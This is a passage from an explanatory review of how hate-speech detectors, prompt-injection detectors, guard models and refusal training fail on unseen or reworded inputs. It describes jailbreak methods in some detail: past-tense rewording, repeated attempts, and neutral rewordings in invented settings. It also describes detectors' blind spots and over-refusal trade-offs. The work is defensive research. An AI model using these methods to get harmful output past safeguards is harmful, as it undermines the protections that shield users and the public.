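| Indonesian | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Malay | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Tamil | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Mandarin | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
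| Tagalog | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Before further training, the models were again weakest on counter-speech. They also had trouble with negated hostile statements but handled open threats and slurs well. These F1 scores aren't comparable with Wang and Song's balanced accuracy, and these models are older, so the two studies don't show how much harder these languages are than English.

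Further training helped all nine open models in Vietnamese but made seven of them worse in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suggest that the Mandarin training posts contained too few of the disguised spellings in the test, such as characters split into their parts. That may be only part of the reason, because seven of the nine models improved on the Singlish test, which also has disguised spellings.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) reports a small test of misogyny detectors on minimal pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Older, lightweight detectors were consistent on at most 82% of the pairs, while a leading language model got everything right. The paper warns against concluding that language models have solved the problem, since perfect scores are easy to get on a constructed test.

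### Training on counterfactual pairs

Röttger and colleagues suggested training detectors on more examples of the kinds they had misclassified, but warned that this might introduce new biases. One source of such examples is counterfactual training data, which people create by editing existing examples just enough to reverse their labels.

Suppose a training set has 50 posts that mention cyclists, all hostile. The word alone then predicts the label, so training gives it a large weight. If editors add a friendly version of each post, "cyclists" appears equally often in hostile and friendly posts, and a large weight no longer reduces training error. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) describes sentiment and hate speech models trained on such equal mixes of original and edited text.

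In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested detectors of sexism and hate speech on harmless posts containing words for groups or gender. Detectors trained on counterfactual data had a higher false positive rate than those trained on the original posts alone, probably because the edits concentrate on the few words that decide the label, so the detector learns to rely on those words and ignore their context. Combining these edits with other kinds reduced the problem.

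#### Leaving functions out of training

*HateCheck* can also serve as training data, since its harmless cases are edits of hateful ones. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tested how far the gains from such training extend to cases the detector has not seen. They trained BERT detectors on part of the test, each time leaving out one function, one target group, or a whole class of related functions, such as both kinds of negation.

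| What training left out | Effect on accuracy for the omitted cases |
|---|---|
| One group | Rose, by more than for omitted functions |
| One function, with related ones still in training | Rose |
| A whole class of functions | Fell slightly, within what chance could produce |

The gain for omitted groups is the least surprising, because the templates differ only in the group's name. Detectors improved on omitted functions only when the training data included related functions. A detector trained without any examples of negation did not get better at negation by training on slurs, questions and misspellings.

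The detectors also got worse at classifying real tweets. For example, a harmless tweet asking for a scholarship had spaces between the letters of its first few words. The detector gave it a 98% probability of being harmless before the extra training and 1% afterwards. *HateCheck* uses spaced-out letters only in hateful sentences, so the detector had learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. Including harmless sentences with the same spacing might have prevented this. A follow-up, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), found that training on ordinary posts and test cases together limits the decline, and that more elaborate training methods can improve results on functions left out of training.

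Developers now use counterfactual pairs to train guard models, which screen what goes into or comes out of an AI model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses pairs of requests on the same topic that differ only in intent. Its developers reason that if every training example mentioning malware is harmful, the guard will also block teachers, journalists and people defending their own systems. They write the harmless request in each pair from the viewpoint of a defender or a scholar. The guard could then learn a new shortcut, treating a scholarly tone as harmless, and miss harmful requests reworded in that tone.

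## Prompt-attack detectors tested on datasets they had never seen

HaloGuard is one of many detectors that screen what people and other software send to AI models for two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as an email or a web page. Suppose a library's AI assistant may recommend novels but must not reveal their endings. A reader who gets it to name the murderer in a mystery has used a jailbreak. If a reviewer hides an instruction in a book review that makes the assistant recommend the reviewer's own novel to everyone, that is a prompt injection.

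Developers usually train prompt-attack detectors on several public datasets. Each dataset has its own format and style, and many contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector can often get the label right just by recognising the dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested detectors on a dataset absent from their training.

### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections in emails and in the output of software tools, and attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot. The harmless prompts include ordinary questions to chatbots and emails from Enron. For the main test, he merged two password datasets, leaving 17 datasets.

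His detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, he used the 4,096 activations that the last layer produces at the end of the user's message. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts only these weights, not Llama's.

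He tested the probe in two ways on each of four language models. For ordinary cross-validation, he shuffled the datasets together, trained on four-fifths of the prompts and tested on the rest, rotating until he had tested on every prompt. For leave-one-dataset-out testing, he withheld each dataset from training in turn and tested on it, much as other researchers withheld image generators from deepfake detectors.

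| Language model | AUC, shuffled | AUC, one dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt outranks a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase. Some of that increase may be due to how Fomin computed the AUC of 0.912, which pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own prompts well.

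Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't depend on pooling. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on other prompts from the same dataset with a probe trained without any prompts from that dataset.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
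| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so their row shows the false positive rate rising from 0.8% to 17.4%. The 2.5-point deepset gap is too small to mean much, because it amounts to about three of the 116 prompts in the official test set. SafeGuard's gap may be small because other datasets in the collection resemble it. Fomin warns that the test underestimates the problem when datasets were built in the same way.

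Detection rates could differ widely between datasets with the same kind of attack. When left out of training, AdvBench and HarmBench, which both consist of harmful requests, had detection rates of 91% and 43%. InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, had a detection rate of 99% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. The choice of layer could matter as much as the choice of model. On BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code, the Llama probe was right 63% of the time with activations from layer 31 and 14% with those from layer 25. All four models had an AUC above 0.99 on the shuffled test, so it did not reveal such differences between them.

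Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of the training data. Without any harmful requests in training, the probe's accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Leaving out all the jailbreaks or all the injections lowered accuracy by only about a point compared with leaving out one dataset at a time. Related datasets had therefore contributed little to accuracy on these two categories.

### Recognising the dataset

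Fomin tested whether the probe could be using the dataset as a shortcut by training another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. When a dataset contains only attacks, any feature that identifies it also predicts the label. For instance, every Mosscap item is malicious and opens with the same instructions about a secret password. A detector could label them all correctly by recognising those instructions, without learning anything about how people try to extract the password.

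The 96.6% comes from a classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features. With raw activations, the classifier named the right dataset 89.1% of the time. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features. This one has 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active for any given piece of text. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or email formatting, which makes it easier to see what a classifier relies on.

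Fomin then looked for features whose usefulness depended on a single dataset. He trained a detector on all the datasets and noted each feature's weight *w*. He retrained it without dataset *i* and noted the new weight *w*₋ᵢ, repeating this for every dataset. A feature's retention is the smallest ratio he found:

r = minᵢ (*w*₋ᵢ / *w*)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when training includes all the datasets. Its weight is 1.9 without one dataset, 2.1 without another, and 0.06 without a third. The ratios to the original weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, so its retention is the lowest of these, 0.03. Nearly all of its weight came from the third dataset. One real feature also had a retention of 0.03, because it lost 97% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

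He counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. For Llama, lowering the cut-off to 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts, and raising it to 0.7 gives 28. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least one and a half times as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so they would have looked like real signs of an attack to anyone who checked only how common they were in each group.

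Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant to harm, though. If only one dataset has many examples of a certain attack, a feature that correctly identifies the attack will also lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Mosscap, which supplies almost all the password attacks, accounted for more of the shortcuts than any other dataset.

### Removing the shortcuts did not close the gap

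Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector, but its average AUC on left-out datasets with both kinds of prompt barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866. He therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on unseen datasets. His explanation is that the detector relies on other features instead. For example, every item in LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails, has a subject and a body in the same layout, so a detector that can no longer use the subject line may still recognise the layout of the body.

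He also tried seven standard fixes, including removing shortcut features from the Gemma detector. The table shows how each one changed the overall result on the left-out datasets.

| Repair | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Remove the 16 combinations of activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset the same total weight in training | −1.0 |
| Give large datasets less weight, but not as little as that | −0.5 |
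| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the methods Fomin tested came close to closing the gap. Balancing malicious and harmless prompts was hardly new, since the original detector already used a version of it. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately and doesn't rule out that better settings exist.

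The first repair in the table made things worse, which Fomin considers the most informative result. Removing 16 random combinations changed almost nothing, so the ones that identify the dataset must also carry some information about attacks. The effect varied greatly between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on LLMail and falling by 34 on InjecAgent. This may be because some attacks come in a characteristic setting. For example, all of InjecAgent's attacks arrive in tool output, and a detector that can't distinguish tool output from a user's question may be less able to detect an instruction that doesn't belong there.

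Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor that could benefit if customers came to distrust existing detectors. His main finding also counts against his own probes, and he has published the code. His comparison with other companies' products deserves more caution. He writes that his probe detects injections in outside material better than Meta's Prompt Guard 2 at equal false positive rates. But at Prompt Guard's false positive rate of 0.4%, his own results show that Prompt Guard caught 37% of these injections and the probe caught 21%. He also tested on fixed datasets, so his results don't measure how well a detector would do against attackers who adapt to it.

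### The form of the training inputs

Other studies provide more direct evidence that detectors rely on form. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on harmless versions of malicious prompts that kept the original sentence patterns. In one set of tests, the probes correctly classified 99% to 100% of the malicious prompts from four datasets but only 18% to 37% of the harmless versions. The probes had learned to react to the way people phrase instructions and to words that often occur in harmful requests.

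*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined 15 published detectors of prompt injection and the training data of two of them. The tests covered BIPIA and two collections of tasks for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, in which a model uses software tools to manage a calendar or a customer's order. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model and recorded the output, which was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the underlying data, ran the calls again, and counted any output that changed as an injection. The table gives the detection rates of four detectors at a false positive rate of 1%.

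| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which missed nearly every attack on AgentDojo. At its usual threshold, PIGuard also flagged 30% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. It gave the highest possible score to one of them, a short message confirming a password change.

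PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its 95.1% on BIPIA is close to a result on data from the same source as its training set. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short, standalone prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of attacks using those 53 and 55.8% of attacks using the other nine. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help PIGuard detect it in a different setting, though nine instructions is a small sample for comparison.

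Horizon-Labs performed best on both agent collections. Liu found no overlap between the detector's training data and any of the tests, but its training inputs looked like the material agents handle. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. Only two detectors had enough published information to check this, and the search for overlap could find only exact copies.

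### Guard models on public and newly written prompts

Companies that publish guard models often don't reveal all the training data, so outsiders can't repeat Fomin's test on them, but they can write new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as research or a company's security check. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

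These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard that never flagged anything would therefore classify 38% of the public prompts correctly and 7% of the new ones, a 31-point drop due entirely to the mix of prompts.

The last two columns show estimated detection rates for the harmful prompts alone. The estimates use Young's totals and assume that each guard did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

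| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection rate, public | Estimated detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

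The three best guards did get much worse on new attacks, with estimated detection rates falling by 39 to 61 points. For the other three, most of the reported drop disappears when detection rates are compared instead of accuracy. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy but only about 3 points of detection, because it had missed most of the public attacks too. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. It caught more of them, but it wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts, and in 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of judging it.

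Young offers two main explanations for the drops. The guards may have overfitted, learning the typical style of public attack prompts instead of what makes a request harmful. Or their training data may have included the public prompts, which he calls contamination. He could not prove contamination, and Fomin's results show that accuracy can drop without it. Fomin's probes were up to 25 points less accurate on unseen datasets than on official test sets that were separate from their training prompts.

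The new prompts may also be harder to judge. Young wrote them himself and may have favoured kinds he expected to succeed. In one of his examples, the writer claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to a database. A genuine supplier might send the same message, so a guard can't determine the right label from the message alone. But the experts who labelled the new prompts agreed closely. Young estimates that using only 145 prompts gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is too small to explain how far the best guards dropped.

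### Instructions for model judges

A developer can also ask a general language model whether a prompt is an attack, without training a detector. The results then depend on the wording of the question. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of its instructions and tested each on the same 10,054 prompts, a mix of harmless prompts and injections in outside material.

| Instructions to the judge | Detection rate | False positive rate |
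|---|---|---|
| A plain request to answer safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| The same, naming this kind of injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples added | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| The role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The analyst version had a high detection rate, but it also flagged 91% of harmless BIPIA emails. Changing the instructions works largely like moving a threshold, as switching between versions of GPT-4 did in the test by Evertz and colleagues. But naming the kind of attack more than doubled the detection rate and also lowered the false positive rate, and moving a threshold can't do both. A fifth version, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, produced no usable verdicts because the answers broke off too early.

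Liu's judges, two models of similar size, also received the user's request. They had to answer whether a tool's output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the two agent collections but only 15% and 8% in BIPIA. Liu attributes the difference to that question, which fits some attackers' goals better than others. For example, an injection that makes the assistant answer the user's question in reverse only changes how the assistant carries out the task.

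Dedicated guard models can be sensitive to instructions too. Young ran five of them with seven instruction templates each. Across the templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point, while the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B varied by 20.7. Qwen3Guard was the steadiest of the five but had the largest drop on new prompts. This counts against Young's suggestion that steady results across templates may indicate that a guard will cope with new attacks.

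### Detection at a usable threshold

Even an AUC as high as 0.912 is a poor guide to how many attacks a detector will catch at a tolerable false positive rate. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They trained the detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets, then tested them on other prompts from the same datasets and on three datasets not used in training. One of those three combines injections with NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The table gives average results for DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

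| Test set | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.99 | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.85 | 34% | 52% | 59% |
| Injections and look-alikes | 0.88 | 35% | 60% | 64% |
| Qualifire | 0.82 | 10% | 29% | 45% |

The 74% is rough because that test had only 40 harmless prompts. A single false alarm would already put the false-alarm rate at 2.5%, so the threshold had to be above the highest-scoring harmless prompt. Results on the look-alikes varied widely with the random split of the training data, and the 60% has a standard deviation of 37 points across three splits.

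No detector was best on every dataset and measure. On the look-alikes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had a macro F1 of 0.81, against 0.73 for DeBERTa, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. LLM Guard, a ready-made product that Akinrele and Gowda didn't retrain, caught none of the attacks among the look-alikes at that rate, and only 0.3% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. On Qualifire, it did slightly better than their own detectors at both rates. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an earlier comparison of 18 defences, also found that simple methods could compete with more elaborate ones on unfamiliar attacks.

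Akinrele and Gowda tentatively blame poor calibration, meaning that a detector's scores don't match the actual probability of an attack. The usual correction rescales the scores without changing their order. That can help a developer choose a threshold in advance, but it can't raise the detection rates in the table, which depend only on the order. Suppose a detector scores 100 attacks at 0.9, two of 100 harmless prompts at 0.99 and the other 98 below 0.5. Its AUC is 0.98. But any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags both high-scoring harmless prompts, and a false positive rate of 1% allows only one false alarm, so at that rate the detector catches nothing. To catch any attacks, it would have to rank them above at least one of those two prompts.

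A developer also has to choose the threshold before knowing what real traffic will look like. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set the thresholds to target a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a collection of tidy, purpose-written instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, the rate for one detector, MTK, was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. In Fomin's test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on which dataset was left out.

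Some evaluations now require detectors to use the same threshold on every dataset. *Gate AI* (2026) applies one threshold, with at most 1% false positives, to 16 public datasets. It includes leave-one-dataset-out testing as an extra check, but its main result comes from a shuffled test.

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold using real users' prompts, false positives came closer to the target. This also showed that the detectors missed a large share of certain kinds of attack, in some cases despite a high AUC. Changing the example prompts that a detector compares new prompts with could improve detection of one kind of attack and worsen it for others.

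## Reworded harmful requests and the limits of refusal training

Developers can also train a language model to refuse harmful requests itself, using examples of requests to decline. The model then acts as its own detector and has similar trouble with near variants of those examples.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a model will try to answer almost any request. Developers then fine-tune it on sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." The penalty works much as it does for a spoiler detector, falling as the model gives the refusal a higher probability. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

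The trained model has no visible threshold, and the nearest thing to a score is the probability that it will refuse. An ordinary classifier gives the same input the same verdict every time, but chat software usually picks words partly at random, so a request with a 90% chance of refusal still gets an answer about one time in ten.

No training set can include every wording of every harmful request, so developers rely on the model to refuse requests worded in ways it has not seen. Models often do this. For example, those trained to refuse in English tend to refuse in other languages too, according to research cited in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024). That paper tests a smaller change, from the present tense to the past.

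Suppose a library's AI assistant must not explain how the crime in a mystery novel was committed. A reader asks, "How does the murderer get into the locked room?" and the assistant declines. The reader then asks in the past tense, "How did the murderer get into the locked room?" The second question is a near variant of the first because both have the same answer.

### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and covered ten categories. They tried each request up to 20 times on each of eight models, with a new rewording each time, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one reply unsafe. The last column of the table gives the verdicts of a stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, on the same past-tense attacks.

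| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts | Past tense, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
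| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

Llama-3 did best, but it ran with an extra instruction that encourages refusals. R2D2's developers had trained it to withstand attacks that add computed strings of characters to a request, but this training gave it no protection against a change of tense. Similarly, GPT-4o resisted these strings better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense. Strings computed on another model succeeded on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

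The researchers offer two guesses about why the future tense worked less well. The training examples may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat questions about history as more innocent. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, provide some support for the second guess. In their reasoning summaries, they sometimes noted that a request might be harmful but then treated it as a question about history. The past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview. OpenAI's separate input filter blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

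#### Tense and repetition

The rise from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o came from both rewording the requests in the past tense and giving the attacker 20 attempts at each. A single past-tense attempt per request raised the success rate to 57%, and the other 19 attempts added 31 points.

The rewording also turned instructions into questions, so even the first step isn't due to tense alone. The future-tense test is a useful comparison because it also turned instructions into questions and allowed the same number of attempts. Its success rate was 61% on GPT-4o, 27 points below the past tense. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the difference was 48 points. A more direct comparison would use 20 rewordings that stay in the present tense, but the study gives no figure for that.

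Extra attempts helped less than one might expect. If every request had the same 57% chance on every attempt, the share of requests that succeed at least once in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.57)ⁿ

which gives 98.5% after only five. The actual figure after 20 was 88%, so the chance must have varied a great deal from one request to another. GPT-4o answered some requests readily and refused others however often the attacker tried. On many models the success rate began to level off after ten attempts.

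*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a different attack on Claude Sonnet 4, and repetition mattered more. The attack succeeded 12% of the time on a single try and on 44% of requests when repeated up to the maximum number of tries. Success rates for reworded requests are therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

#### Training on past-tense examples

To test a fix, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the resulting models on the other 50 requests. They also measured over-refusal, in effect the false positive rate, as the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that the model declined.

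| Refusals as a share of the training examples | Attack success, 20 attempts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack, but of the versions that stopped it completely, even the one with the fewest over-refusals refused 22 of the 100 harmless requests, up from 3. The researchers instead highlight the 2% version, which had lower attack success and over-refusal rates than Llama-3 8B (27% and 19%). They expect more data to improve the trade-off further.

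The 50 test requests were new to the model, but the same tool had reworded them in the same way as the training requests. The result shows that the repair extends to new requests in a familiar form. The study doesn't report whether the repaired model also resisted harmful requests reworded in the future tense, or how often it refused ordinary questions about history, which are the harmless requests this training makes it most likely to mistake for harmful ones.

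*ASGuard* (2025) tried to repair the mechanism that lets harmful requests through when they are reworded in the past tense. It identified parts of Llama 3.1 that respond to tense, whose activations a simple classifier could use to tell past-tense prompts from present-tense ones. According to the paper, the model still represents a past-tense request as harmful, but the tense signal prevents the refusal. The repair rescales the activations of these parts. Rescaling only the parts that respond most strongly to tense worked less well than rescaling the whole group, which suggests that the model doesn't process tense, harm and refusal separately.

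### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models were particularly vulnerable to harmful requests phrased in the past tense, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* In the magazine's example, they refused a direct request to promote racism but answered in detail when asked how people had done so in the past.

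The main score in that test covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 88% for GPT-4o. It also depended on an automatic grader that made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for the grader's errors. Both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, which makes the results more informative about refusal training but less informative about the products people use.

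Some newer models are much less likely to comply with reworded harmful requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reworded such requests to make them more persuasive, using single attempts with no feedback from earlier failures. It counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges found the reply harmful. The attack succeeded in 3.0% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Fable 5, but 7.6% on the later Fable 5.1, so a newer version isn't necessarily safer. An automated search that adapted to the models' replies had success rates of 5.0% to 8.8% across the three models. These rates are per attempt, and someone who keeps trying with the same request may succeed more often.

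Companies differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as methods that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a method that works on half of all requests would not count as universal, and neither of these 2026 studies repeated the past-tense experiment.

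### Alarm words in safety datasets

The past-tense attack worked less often on requests for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think these requests contain more words that mark them as harmful in any tense. If a model refuses mainly because of such words, a test full of requests that contain them will make the model look safer than it is. On the book forum, a test post might read, "Here is a spoiler that will ruin the ending without the moderators noticing," though few people who post spoilers would word them that way.

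In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited two of the most widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. They listed the 40 most frequent words in the combined collections, then the most frequent phrases of two and three words. Overt expressions such as "steal" and "without getting caught" were unusually prominent. But they didn't count how many requests contain such expressions, and they removed common instruction words such as "write" and "create" from the lists, which makes the overt expressions stand out more.

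Their evidence of duplication is firmer. They computed how similar each request was to every other in its collection, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-copy at a cut-off of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At a looser cut-off of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its requests counted as duplicates at 0.85, against 3.5% of the maths problems.

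Duplicate requests distort an average because one refusal can count many times. Suppose 30 of 100 test requests are copies of the same request. A model that refuses that request and answers half of the other 70 has an attack success rate of 35%. With the copies merged, it answers 35 of 71 requests, or 49%. When Golchin and Wetter merged the near-duplicates in AdvBench, 207 requests remained.

#### Attack success without the alarm words

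They then had a language model rewrite each request in neutral language and an invented setting while trying to keep the request's aim. The table gives average attack success across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GLM 5.1 and GPT-4o. StrongREJECT is a third collection, which the researchers had not used to design the method. The last column includes further rewordings that take account of earlier failures.

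| Collection | Original requests | One rewording | Three to five rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% | 91.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% | 98.0% |

After one rewording, the success rate on AdvBench rose from 0% to 81% for GPT-4o, and the lowest rate for any model was 80%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Repetition can't explain a jump this early. Models that differ in age, size and developer all did badly, so Golchin and Wetter infer that companies' own safety tests and training probably depend on similar alarm words. They base this on the results alone, since they have no access to that material.

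The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the alarm words, because every rewording changed both the vocabulary and the setting. A model that refuses a plainly worded request might answer the same request about an invented world even if the alarm words stayed in. Testing each change separately would show how much it contributes. The study also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, on the grounds that the task doesn't need it, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

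### What counts as a successful attack

#### Whether the request is still the same

A reworded attack has to keep the correct label of the original request, unlike the minimal pairs in HateCheck, which change the label on purpose. Rewording can also change the label by accident. The past-tense version of the question about the locked room is still a request for the same secret. But "Write a review that gives away the ending" might become "How did reviewers give away endings?", which a model could answer by describing reviewing habits without spoiling any book. A model that answers the second version has arguably made no mistake, because the request has become a look-alike.

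Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results fit this distinction. Their attack usually worked when the original request was for general knowledge, but it was sometimes less effective for highly specific tasks, such as writing a poem about a particular event. The o1 models sometimes explained how to write the requested kind of article instead of writing it.

Both studies compared the reply with the aim of the original request, which catches some cases where rewording changed the request. Golchin and Wetter told their judge to rate a reply as safer if it no longer served that aim. Neither study reports that people checked the reworded requests.

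#### Whether the judge is right

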